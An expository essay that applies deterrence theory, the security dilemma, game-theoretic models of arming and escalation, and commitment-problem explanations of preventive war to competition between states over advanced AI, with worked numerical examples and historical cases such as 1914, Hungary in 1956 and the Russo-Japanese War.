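# When more capability weakens deterrence: the security dilemma and arms control for advanced AI

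## Deterrence, resolve and the security dilemma

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade a rival not to act by ensuring that acting would do the rival more harm than good. The practice is ancient, but most of the theory dates from after 1945, when American strategists had to think about nuclear weapons they hoped never to use. The security dilemma, another idea from those years, complicates deterrence because steps that make one state safer can make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. A state already strong enough to deter an attack can therefore become less safe by growing stronger, because a rival that was content not to act may begin to fear for itself and arm, strike first or break an agreement. Scholars of international relations studied this problem in navies and nuclear missiles, and some now study it in advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

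Suppose a state holds an island that a larger neighbour claims, and has put anti-ship missiles along the beaches. The state holding the island is the defender, and the neighbour is the challenger, the state that may try to change the status quo. The defender's capability is what it can do to the challenger in a conflict, regardless of what it is willing to do. Here, that is the number of landing ships it could sink. Its resolve is how much loss and risk it will accept over the island, which may be a great deal if a million of its citizens live there and very little if the place is an uninhabited rock. Credibility is how far the challenger believes that the defender would carry out its threat to fire. The challenger can count missiles from the air, but it has to guess the defender's resolve because it cannot observe it directly.

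Deterrence also depends on assurance, the challenger's belief that the defender will leave it alone if it does not attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating deterrence as a combination of credible threats and assurances. A challenger that expects to be hit whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Suppose the defender buys a second batch of missiles when a landing is already hopeless. The new missiles are surplus capability, more than deterrence needs, but they can reach the challenger's ports and capital, so its generals have to consider whether they are meant for an attack. The purchase therefore weakens the assurance much more than it strengthens the threat.

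A state can deter an attack by denial or by punishment. Denial means being able to make the attack fail, for example with missiles that would sink a landing fleet. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, for example with missile strikes on the attacker's capital, so that the attack might succeed and still leave the attacker worse off. Both aim to preserve the status quo. Making a rival stop something it has already begun is compellence, which scholars generally think is harder. Demanding that a rival close a weapons programme already under way is compellence, even if the state making the demand calls it deterrence.

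### The security dilemma

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe in such a world, the cycle repeats. Herz thought this pattern was as old as human society and that the atomic stand-off of 1950 was only its extreme form.

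Around the same time, the British historian Herbert Butterfield described this trap in *History and Human Relations*. He attributed it to fear and human sinfulness, whereas Herz attributed it to the absence of a higher authority. Butterfield also thought it lay behind all wars, which is too strong a claim. The usual counterexample is the Second World War, because Nazi Germany wanted conquest and its neighbours were right to fear it.

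Most later writers use the version of the security dilemma that the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a safer street without alarming anyone but burglars. States have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. When Germany began to build its own fleet before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British navy already threatened Germany's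 colonies and trade, whatever London intended. The dilemma varies in severity, and it can nearly vanish where defence is easier than attack and a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Two accounts of how wars start imply opposite answers about how the defender should respond when the challenger protests about the new missiles. A handout for a course on American foreign policy, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another in the belief that this will improve its behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds more threats or punishment, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the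 original mistake is a concession, and the remedy is to stand firm. After the concession, the other side decides that its threats worked, asks for more, and no longer takes warnings seriously, so it goes a step too far when the conceding state finally means what it says.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis links the spiral model to 1914, when threats created insecurity, and the deterrence model to 1939, when Britain had spent years taking full account of Germany's supposed security needs. For the same rival, the two models imply opposite policies on surplus capability. If the challenger protests out of fear, the second batch of missiles was a mistake and the defender should offer to withdraw it. If the challenger is testing the defender's resolve, withdrawing the missiles invites further demands.

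States are bad at telling the two apart, partly because each tends to think its own peaceful aims are obvious. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, citing the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate the failure of empathy that drives spirals. A state that believes its rival knows it is harmless will read every countermeasure as aggression. Jervis criticizes the opposite error just as strongly. British leaders had learned from 1914 to look for insecurity behind hostility, so they were predisposed to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Their policy might have suited a Germany content with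 the status quo, but it "helped destroy Europe".

The handout lists questions to consider about a rival. Is it an aggressor, and does it know that it is one? (An aggressor that thinks itself the victim may be safer to conciliate.) Are its claims legitimate, and does it see them that way? Is it strong, and therefore likely to credit a concession to its threats rather than to the justice of its case? Would the concession make it strong enough to take later what it now has to ask for? Most of these questions depend on the rival's intentions, and governments have a poor record of judging intentions. Jervis (1988) observes in *War and Misperception* that overestimates and underestimates of hostility have both led to war. Before the First World War, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed in writing about what Germany wanted. More than seventy years later, with the archives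 open, Jervis still could not say for sure whether the answer that guided British policy had been right. A government deciding how much AI capability is enough will have to judge its rivals' intentions in less time and with fewer documents.

Better understanding would not end every spiral. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes spirals that rest on a mistake, such as the belief that others usually give in to threats, from those in which a state knows that its measures will frighten others but sees no other way to be safe. He would keep the term "spiral model" for the mistaken kind. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, instead treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The cause of a spiral matters more than the label because it affects the remedy. History lessons and frank talk may correct a mistake. If two well-informed governments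 have good reason to fear each other, then what they can do to each other, or what each can see of the other, has to change.

### Two games

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, but at great expense. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing, but this was still better than letting Russia build alone. Nicholson therefore favoured building. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that Nicholson never mentions the case in which neither side builds.

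That missing case determines which game the two states are in. Jervis uses two games, and in each, states A and B choose simultaneously whether to arm or hold back. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by arming whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or arms (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would be even more tempted to take the lead.

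The stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt, also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma, takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can eat well if they all stay at their posts to trap a stag, but who lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. In this game, mutual restraint is each side's first choice, and once both are showing restraint, neither has a reason to arm. Mutual arming is stable too, because a state that expects its rival to arm does better to arm as well.

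A's choice then depends on how much it trusts B, and if the payoffs measure amounts and not just a ranking, we can calculate how much trust is enough. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B holds back. Holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, or 1 + 3p. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. If holding back while B arms would be a catastrophe for A, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12/13. A must then be more than 92 per cent sure that B will hold back, even though A wants peace exactly as much as before. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day, and so goes after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

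Either table can mislead if relied on too heavily. Wagner argues in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem they are meant to explain, and that a security dilemma as commonly defined need not have the consequences people draw from it. His criticism has merit because real states arm gradually, over years, while watching each other, and neither table allows for a state that does not know its rival's preferences. The games still help distinguish two obstacles to restraint, greed for a lead and fear of falling behind, which call for different remedies.

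### Arms control, verification and AI

Arms control is a remedy that rivals can use while they are still enemies. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin identified its essential feature as a common interest and the possibility of "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" over their military establishments. This was an odd idea in 1950s America, where most people who cared about disarmament kept it apart from military policy, and claiming shared interests with Moscow could look soft on communism. Jervis stresses how radical it was to place the common interest in military policy itself, where common sense saw the most conflict. Arms control also does not require good intentions on all sides. Even in the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other in battle, although Japan often used chemical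 weapons against Chinese troops. But the more aggressive the rival, the less often good arms control and good military policy coincide.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties keep to an agreement. In the stag hunt, it gives each side a reason to raise its estimate of p, and it warns a state that its rival is cheating in time for the state to recover. If this warning raises A's payoff when its rival cheats from −10 to 0, the trust A needs in order to cooperate falls from 92 per cent to 67 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, evidence of the other side's restraint gives neither side a reason to cooperate. If the game is repeated, each side can answer cheating with cheating, provided it can detect it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, therefore gives weight to a state's ability to tell whether others are cooperating or defecting.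 Jervis also suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that no single betrayal does much harm.

Inspectors can report on what a state is doing now, but Jervis concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the state won't develop aggressive intentions later, for example under its next government. Politics may matter more than technique in arms control. Looking back on the end of the Cold War, Jervis credited the sudden progress in arms control more to change inside the Soviet Union than to ingenuity or new technology.

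An agreement on AI would have to specify what it limits, and AI capability is harder to define than a stock of missiles. It includes computing power (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), the trained models themselves, and whatever a state can do with them. Lonergan compares AI to electricity more than to nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology that works through other things. The military uses she lists include intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, drones, offensive and defensive cyber operations, and perhaps the command of nuclear forces. Research is another important use, including research on the next generation of models, which may help a leading state extend its lead. Private firms hold most of this capability and serve civilian customers with the same systems, and the models are opaque even to the engineers who build them, so a rival can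 learn only part of what it wants to know by counting chips. Some uses may also make a threat more credible while weakening assurance. Handing a decision to strike back to an AI system may make the threat more believable, Lonergan argues, but if nobody can easily call the system off, the rival has less reason to believe that restraint will keep it safe.

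## How much capability deterrence needs

For much of the Cold War, the usual advice to both superpowers was to leave the balance between them alone. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) traces this advice to classical deterrence theory, which warned each side neither to "build down" until it could no longer do the other unacceptable damage nor to "build up" in search of an advantage. Zagare and Kilgour think both the theory's logic and its evidence are flawed. Even if the advice was right, the state holding the island couldn't use it to work out how many missiles are enough. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) offers a way to calculate this.

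Schram models two nuclear-armed states in a dispute that matters to both, but not enough for either to launch a nuclear attack on purpose. They might still fight over it with conventional forces, and the fighting could turn nuclear by accident. An early-warning system might fail when everyone expects an attack, a unit might misread a map and stray into the wrong area, or a strike on the enemy's communications might also cut off its nuclear forces. Schelling argued in the 1960s that raising the risk of a larger war was a main consequence of any limited war, and possibly a reason for fighting one, and Schram represents that risk as a term in an equation.

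### The order of moves

The defender moves first, choosing its forces from the range it can field. These forces determine p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger sees p and decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, the defender keeps the island. If it does, the defender either gives up the island or fights. Each state knows everything about the other, including how much the other wants the island.

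| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the defender's chance of winning, if the war ends conventionally |
| vC, vD | what the island is worth to the challenger and to the defender |
| cC, cD | what each loses per unit of time by fighting |
| n | the rate at which a war turns nuclear by accident |
| NC, ND | what each would lose in a nuclear exchange |
| α | how fast wars end conventionally, before allowing for the balance of forces |
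| K(p) | what the defender pays for the forces that give it a chance p |

If the challenger leaves the island alone, it gets 0 and the defender gets vD − K(p), where K(p) is the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender gives way, the challenger gets vC and the defender gets −K(p). In the model, vC and vD measure resolve.

A war can end conventionally or in a nuclear exchange. Each ending has a hazard rate, which is its chance of happening per unit of time while the war is still going on. The rate for a nuclear exchange is n. The rate for a conventional ending is α/(p(1 − p)), which depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. It is 4α when p is 0.5 and about 11α when p is 0.9 or 0.1, so a lopsided war tends to end conventionally nearly three times as fast.

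### The two conditions

Deterrence requires that the challenger would rather leave the island alone than fight for it. While a war lasts, the challenger loses cC per unit of time in fighting costs and nNC in expected nuclear losses. It also stands to gain. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), and the challenger wins with probability 1 − p, so the two factors of 1 − p cancel and it expects to gain at the rate αvC/p. These rates stay the same for as long as the war goes on, which means that the length of the war affects the size of the challenger's gain or loss but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The challenger therefore has no reason to fight if αvC/p is no more than cC + nNC, or, rearranged,

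p ≥ αvC/(cC + nNC).

The other condition is that the defender would rather fight than give up the island. It wins with probability p, so it expects to gain at the rate αvD/(1 − p), and it is willing to fight if this is at least cD + nND. That gives

p ≥ 1 − αvD/(cD + nND).

The cost of arming does not appear because the defender has already paid it when it decides whether to fight. Schram calls the first condition the challenger's war cost constraint. It holds when the threatened war would be bad enough for the challenger. The second, the defender's war participation constraint, holds when the threat is credible. Deterrence needs both, so the deterrence threshold is the larger of the two values of p.

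### A worked example

Suppose the two states are alike, with α = 1. The island is worth 3 to each, each loses 4 per unit of time by fighting, and nN is 1 for both. The challenger's condition requires p to be at least 3/(4 + 1), or 0.6. The defender's condition requires p to be at least 1 − 3/(4 + 1), or 0.4. The threshold is therefore 0.6.

If p is below 0.4, the challenger takes the island and the defender doesn't fight. If p is above 0.6, the challenger doesn't try. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the challenger tries to take the island even though the defender will fight, so there is a war. A defender that arms enough to raise p from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore ends up in a war instead of losing the island without one. It would rarely want to stop there, because if n is 0.02 and N is 50, a war at p = 0.5 is worth about 0.25 to the defender, while deterring the challenger leaves it with an island worth 3,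 in both cases before it pays for its forces. Stopping at 0.5 makes sense only if further arms are unavailable or extremely expensive.

We can now raise the danger of escalation, so that nN rises from 1 to 1.5, and compare this dispute with a second one in which the island is worth only 2 to each side.

| | Challenger's condition | Defender's condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3, nN = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
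| v = 3, nN = 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| v = 2, nN = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| v = 2, nN = 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both disputes start with the same threshold, but the same increase in escalation risk lowers it in one and raises it in the other. The added risk makes war worse for both states in each case, but a different state's willingness to fight determines the threshold in each dispute. When the island is worth 3, the defender is already willing to fight with a 0.4 chance of winning, and any arms it buys beyond that point serve to deter a challenger that badly wants the island. Escalation risk also helps deter the challenger, so the defender needs fewer arms. When the island is worth 2, the challenger would not want a war at 0.5, but it doesn't expect one because it knows the defender won't fight at those odds. More risk makes the defender even more reluctant, so it needs a better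 chance of winning before it will fight.

As escalation risk grows, it can also stop reducing the arms a defender needs and start increasing them. In the dispute over the island worth 3, the threshold falls until nN reaches 2, where both conditions require 0.5. Beyond that point, the defender's own reluctance sets the threshold, which rises to 0.67 when nN is 5, above its starting level.

Unequal resolve makes a bigger difference than any of this. If nN is again 1 and the island is worth 4 to the defender and 1 to the challenger, both conditions require only p = 0.2, so the defender can deter an attack with forces that would probably lose the war. If the values are swapped, both require p = 0.8. If the challenger values the island at 5, its condition requires p = 1, which no defender can reach, so the defender can only fight or give up the island.

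Schram thinks West Germany was a dispute of the first kind, since both NATO and the Soviet Union cared a great deal about it. Without nuclear weapons, NATO would have needed larger and more expensive armies to protect it. Many Cold War crises in Latin America, Africa and Asia were closer to the second kind, and nuclear danger may have made deterrence harder there. This goes against Kenneth Waltz's argument that the threat of nuclear catastrophe reduces the need for large conventional forces. It also helps explain why the Eisenhower administration had trouble replacing expensive conventional forces with nuclear threats. Schram suggests that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have obliged the United States to commit more troops, because staying in the war would have become more dangerous.

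Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise n. By the same calculation, a state that automated its nuclear forces to save money on its army would need a bigger army in any dispute where its willingness to fight was already in doubt.

### The military balance and the risk of escalation

Wars between evenly matched sides last longer, which leaves more time for accidents, so the chance that a war turns nuclear rises and then falls as p increases. That chance is n divided by n + α/(p(1 − p)). In one of Schram's illustrations, with α at 0.1 and n at 0.04, it is about 9 per cent when the sides are equal and about 3.5 per cent when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A defender that adds forces therefore makes a war more dangerous until it reaches parity, and less dangerous after that. In Schram's model, a war is most likely to end in catastrophe at parity, which many balance-of-power theorists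 thought of as a source of peace because neither side could expect to win easily. They may still have been right about how often wars start.

In the model in Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a challenger decides how much military force to bring to a dispute, and the defender then decides how much nuclear risk to create. More force improves the challenger's chance of winning but always adds to the risk, so the challenger has to trade one against the other. The more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger brings. Powell also finds that when risk rises more steeply with force, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely, a pattern known as the stability–instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* (2025) starts from the same trade-off and argues that a state trying to coerce a nuclear-armed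 rival needs a limited conventional option that can succeed without escalating further than the state is prepared to risk.

Powell's account fits the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir but held back much of their military capability. Schram argues that it does not fit cases in which a nuclear-armed state immediately used overwhelming force. In Schram's model, a defender that expects to fight wants to avoid parity, and may do so by arming either more or less. In one illustration, raising the parameter n from 0 to 0.015 leads a defender that values the asset at 35 to arm less and one that values it at 49 to arm more. The expected war gets shorter in both cases.

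Schram's main historical case is Hungary in 1956. Revolutionaries had killed or driven out much of the communist leadership, and a new government under Imre Nagy had taken office. Soviet leaders considered negotiating with it, but within days they changed their minds and sent in 30,000 troops, who surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in about a week. In the model, the Soviet Union was the defender, protecting the existing order in Eastern Europe, and the West was the potential challenger. The Eisenhower administration had talked publicly of rolling back Soviet influence, by force if necessary, and Moscow thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation. Powell's model would predict caution. Schram's explanation is that a quick, one-sided operation left little time for Western intervention or for a drawn-out war that might turn nuclear. When Nikita Khrushchev's son later asked why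 the Americans had stayed out, Khrushchev replied that "possibly they simply did not have time".

The remark fits Schram's explanation, but it would fit several others too. *Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026), a replication by AI agents and so a weak authority on history, lists some of them: Khrushchev's vulnerability at home after he had denounced Stalin, the fear that revolt would spread to Poland, and the Suez crisis, which was occupying the West at the time. Schram admits that governments generally like to end revolutions quickly. The explanation also conflicts with the model's logic. Since the West did not intervene, the model implies that Soviet forces had deterred it, and a defender that is sure of deterring a challenger has no reason to prepare for a short war. Schram's reading works only if Soviet leaders were unsure whether the West would stay out. They may well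 have been, but this version of the model does not include uncertainty.

The hump depends on the assumption that danger builds up over time. A sudden heavy defeat might instead frighten the losing side into using its nuclear weapons while it still has them, and officers who have to decide in minutes may decide badly. Schram leaves both possibilities to later research. Studies of past conflicts offer decent support for a link between parity and long wars, though Schram notes that the link does not always hold.

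The two conditions do not depend on the hump. Suppose that wars ended at a constant rate α, whatever the balance of forces. The challenger's condition would become p ≥ 1 − (cC + nNC)/(αvC), and the defender's would become p ≥ (cD + nND)/(αvD). More risk would still lower the first threshold and raise the second. In the online *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), Schram also shows that the model can accommodate a risk that only rises with force, and that it then loses the result about shorter wars but keeps its other main results. So the claim that nuclear risk sometimes reduces the arms needed and sometimes increases them is better supported than the explanation of Hungary.

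### What a surplus does in the model

In this model, surplus capability is wasteful but never dangerous. If the defender in the first example arms to 0.9 when 0.6 would have been enough, the challenger stays at home, as it would have anyway. The defender keeps its island but pays for forces it did not need. No defender in the model would choose this if everything were known, but one whose resolve is in doubt may arm beyond the threshold to prove that it would fight. If a war still broke out, the surplus would make it shorter and less likely to turn nuclear.

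This follows from how Schram set up the game. A challenger that leaves the island alone gets 0 whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. The defender cannot attack the challenger first, so the challenger has nothing to fear from the defender's missiles unless it goes after the island. In effect, the model assumes perfect assurance. A neighbour without that assurance might expect something worse than 0 from sitting still, and the worse its prospects look, the more attractive war becomes. One extension in Schram's *Appendix* gives the challenger a reason to fight early, because power is about to shift towards the defender, but that shift happens on a fixed schedule whether or not the defender arms.

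The other limit is that only the defender can arm. Schram concedes in a footnote to the main paper that letting the challenger arm would sometimes undermine the results, and the *Appendix* sketches how. The challenger first chooses a low or a high level of arms, and a high level makes every value of p more expensive for the defender. If the defender would deter the challenger even then, the challenger chooses the low level to save money. Otherwise it may arm heavily, and the defender may give up the island.

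Suppose the danger of escalation rises in a dispute of the second kind, where the defender's reluctance sets the threshold. In the original model, the defender then needs more arms. In the sketch, the challenger may realize that the defender has become less willing to fight and that a smaller force can take the island. The defender would then need a higher p against a weaker opponent, which could take more missiles or fewer. Schram says these effects are hard to separate, though they don't rule out the original results.

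Even in the sketch, the challenger arms before the defender does, so it cannot respond to the defender's surplus. Its only reason to arm is to take the island. Neither version includes a neighbour that sees p rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and buys weapons because it fears for its own ports.

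## How extra capability can provoke an attack

That neighbour could also attack. It might fear that the defender is about to strike its ports, or expect to be too weak in a few years to refuse the defender's demands. Either way, the war would be wasteful, because it would destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the island is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the island's value. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out to explain why leaders who understand this still fight.

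Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that two states have a peaceful alternative to war even when they dispute an island that nobody can divide. They could draw lots for it with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage. But nobody can make the loser hand the island over. This is a commitment problem, in which both states prefer a peaceful bargain to war but at least one of them would break it when the time came.

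### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Let b be the probability, in a state's judgement, that its rival is about to attack. Let W be the cost of starting a needless war, and let L be what the state would lose by being struck first in a war that was coming anyway, compared with striking first itself. If it strikes, there is a chance of 1 − b that the rival meant no harm, so the expected cost of the mistake is (1 − b)W. If it waits, the expected cost is bL. It does better to strike when bL is greater than (1 − b)W, or, rearranged, when

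b > W/(W + L).

If a needless war would do a neighbour 30 units of harm and being struck first would do it 10, the neighbour strikes only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the defender is about to attack. If being struck first would do it 40 units of harm, the threshold falls to 43 per cent. A neighbour that put the chance of attack at 50 per cent would therefore wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though its opinion of the defender had not changed.

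L depends mostly on what the first blow would destroy. Missiles that can only sink landing ships barely affect the neighbour's L, but missiles that can hit the airfields, submarines and command posts it would use to retaliate raise it a lot. Two purchases that are equally good at stopping a landing can therefore have very different effects in a crisis. The defender's L matters too. If its new missiles stand in the open, it would lose more by being struck first, which makes it quicker to fire, and the neighbour can work that out. Money spent on hiding or hardening the first batch of missiles lowers the defender's L without threatening the neighbour's ports.

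The fear can also spread to the defender, which began with none. Even if its own critical belief is still 75 per cent, it has to raise its estimate of an attack once it realizes that the neighbour will now strike on a suspicion of 43 per cent. If the new estimate passes 75 per cent, the defender wants to strike first as well. But this spiral needs something to start it. If neither state has any other reason to attack, and each is sure of this, both can leave b at zero and do nothing, as in the stag hunt. A false alarm or an unexplained troop movement could be enough to start the spiral. The calculation leaves out choices that real governments have, such as dispersing their forces or telephoning the other side.

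Powell describes a version that doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. Suppose again that the odds are even and that war would destroy a fifth of the island's value. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 0.6, an attack is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, to whichever side launches it, and an equal division still satisfies both. If it raises the chance to 0.65, an attack is worth 0.52 to each side, and no division of an island worth 1 can give both that much. A state that agrees to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as a sudden shift in power.

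In this model, if a war would destroy half or more of the prize, no first-strike advantage is large enough to cause it. That should reassure two states that can devastate each other no matter who strikes first. But forces that can disarm a rival weaken this safeguard because they reduce the damage an attacker expects from retaliation.

States may also hide strengths that would make a rival cautious, because showing them would spoil a first strike. Fearon's study of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how hidden strength can lead to war. Japan's chief of staff thought the chances of victory were fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Russian leaders expected to win easily and didn't think Japan would dare to fight, so they made no serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan knew how much its own army had improved and, from its spies, how weak the Russian position was. But announcing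 this would not have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

### War now to avoid weakness later

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Doubt that a rival growing stronger will keep today's promises is reason enough to attack, even if the state does not fear a surprise attack and has judged everyone's strength correctly.

Fearon and Powell both model this, and a two-period version shows the logic. Two states compete for an asset worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war today with probability q, but its chance falls to q − Δ tomorrow. A war today gives the winner the asset in both periods. For the moment, suppose fighting costs nothing, tomorrow counts as much as today, both states know q and Δ, and only a war can stop the shift.

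War today is worth 2q to the declining state. If it waits, the most the other side can give it today is the whole asset, worth 1. Tomorrow the risen state could fight and win with probability 1 − q + Δ, so it will accept no smaller share than that, which leaves the declining state q − Δ. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q − Δ. The declining state fights, even if it is offered everything today, when 2q is greater than 1 + q − Δ, or

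q + Δ > 1.

| q = 0.6 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Everything today, then q − Δ | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Share needed today to prevent war | 1.1 (impossible) | 0.9 |

When Δ is 0.3, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up nine-tenths of the asset today. When Δ is 0.5, even the whole asset is not enough. The rising state would also have to give up part of its share tomorrow, when it will be strong enough to refuse.

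In the island example, the neighbour is the declining state if the defender's second batch of missiles will reduce the neighbour's chances in any later war, and the asset is everything the two might quarrel over. The defender can promise never to use the missiles to make demands, and may mean it, but the promise has to bind whoever governs the defender in ten years. It is even less reassuring if those future leaders would gain personally from a war. In another of Powell's models, a faction that expects victory to keep it in office may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle, and better odds of winning make this more likely. The neighbour therefore has reason to worry that extra capability will make the defender's leaders more willing to fight.

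The two-period version makes the cost of war look more decisive than it is. If a war today or tomorrow would destroy a fraction d of the value at stake, the condition for fighting becomes q + Δ > (1 + d)/(1 − d), provided that the risen state can be held to what it would get by fighting. At q = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5, a war that destroyed only 5 per cent of the value would be unattractive. But that is because today is half of all the time there is, which makes "everything today" a generous offer. Powell lets the dispute continue indefinitely. If both sides care enough about the future, the condition becomes

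Δ(1 − d) > d.

One period's concessions are now worth almost nothing. When Δ is 0.5, the declining state fights if the war would destroy less than a third of the value. The threshold falls to about 23 per cent when Δ is 0.3, but the state still fights below it, whereas a bargain was possible at that Δ in the two-period version.

In both versions, the whole shift happens at once. Powell's general condition compares the shift in each period with what fighting would waste, so speed matters as much as size. Suppose a war would destroy 10 per cent of the value. A shift of 0.5 in one step leads to war, but ten steps of 0.05 do not, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. For this reason, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes the period just before one state develops AI far beyond human ability as particularly dangerous.

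A concession can itself cause the shift in power. States sometimes bargain over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so a state that gives way will bargain from a worse position later. Fearon found that this need not lead to war if small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly, since the weakening state can keep giving up a little more. But if the next concession includes the only mountain pass, the odds jump. Powell shows that the jump has to be fairly large to make war certain. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the concession would have to change the odds by at least 25 percentage points.

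Better information doesn't remove this danger. Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939. Powell argues that this made it more willing to fight, because it increasingly doubted that any concession it could accept would satisfy him.

A state may also attack a rival it knows it can deter. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces needed to keep the Soviet Union from attacking. He feared that the expense, if it went on indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell takes this as a comparison between paying for deterrence every year and paying once for a war that removes the threat. Extra capability that forces a rival to keep spending to match it makes war look cheaper to that rival by comparison. Eisenhower raised the possibility of preventive war in the letter but decided against it.

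### Arming that a rival cannot see

Unlike economic growth, buying missiles is a decision. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, and that whether they lead to war depends on whether a rival can see the investment. If the rival can see it, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the rival can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the weapon as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme.

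A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how detection affects the decision to arm. A state can start a secret programme that costs 1 and yields a weapon worth 10 to it. An attack would end the programme and do the state 20 in damage. The rival detects the programme in time with probability s, and attacks if it does. If the rival never attacks without evidence, the programme's expected value is 10(1 − s) − 20s − 1, or 9 − 30s. The state therefore gains by arming whenever s is below 30 per cent.

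When s is above 30 per cent, the rival can safely hold back if it finds nothing, because arming would not have been worthwhile. Below 30 per cent, no fixed response works. If the rival always held back when it found nothing, the state would arm, and if it always attacked, the state would have no reason to arm and the attack would be pointless. In equilibrium, each therefore behaves unpredictably. When s is 20 per cent, the rival has to attack three times in four when it finds nothing, since any lower rate would make arming worthwhile. When s is zero, it has to attack nine times in ten. An innocent state runs the same risk, because the rival can't tell it from a guilty one whose programme has escaped notice.

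In this example, better detection therefore lowers the risk of war, mostly by making it easier to believe that an innocent state has no programme. Better military capability makes the rival willing to attack on weaker suspicion. If the rival would lose 10 from a successful weapon and 4 from a preventive war, it must be 40 per cent sure that the programme exists before it is willing to attack without direct evidence. If it becomes strong enough to lose only 1 from the war, it needs to be only 10 per cent sure. Wars against states with no programme then rise from 60 to 90 per cent of those it starts on suspicion.

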